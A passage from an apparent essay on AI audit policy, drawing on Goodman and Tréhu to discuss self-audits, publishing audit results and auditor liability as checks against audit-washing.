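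Clear criteria would also make audit-washing harder. Goodman and Tréhu discuss a proposed law in Washington, DC, that would have let companies audit themselves for discrimination and report the results and methods to the attorney general. They think self-audits might be enough in that case because the law already defines discrimination, but not where people disagree about what counts as harm. Publishing audits also helps, because readers can see what a narrow audit left out. This works only if companies have to publish bad results too, and some employers in New York City apparently keep theirs private.

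The remaining safeguard is liability. Shareholders can sue a financial auditor who misses a false statement in a company's accounts, and customers misled by an AI audit could have a similar right. Goodman and Tréhu warn that if the standards are unclear, fear of lawsuits could make auditors so cautious that their work becomes useless. The EU's platform auditors may already be this cautious, if they withheld conclusions for fear that the Commission would contradict them. Holding auditors liable for false factual claims, such as saying they tested a product they never opened, would deter the worst audit-washing and still leave them free to make difficult judgments.
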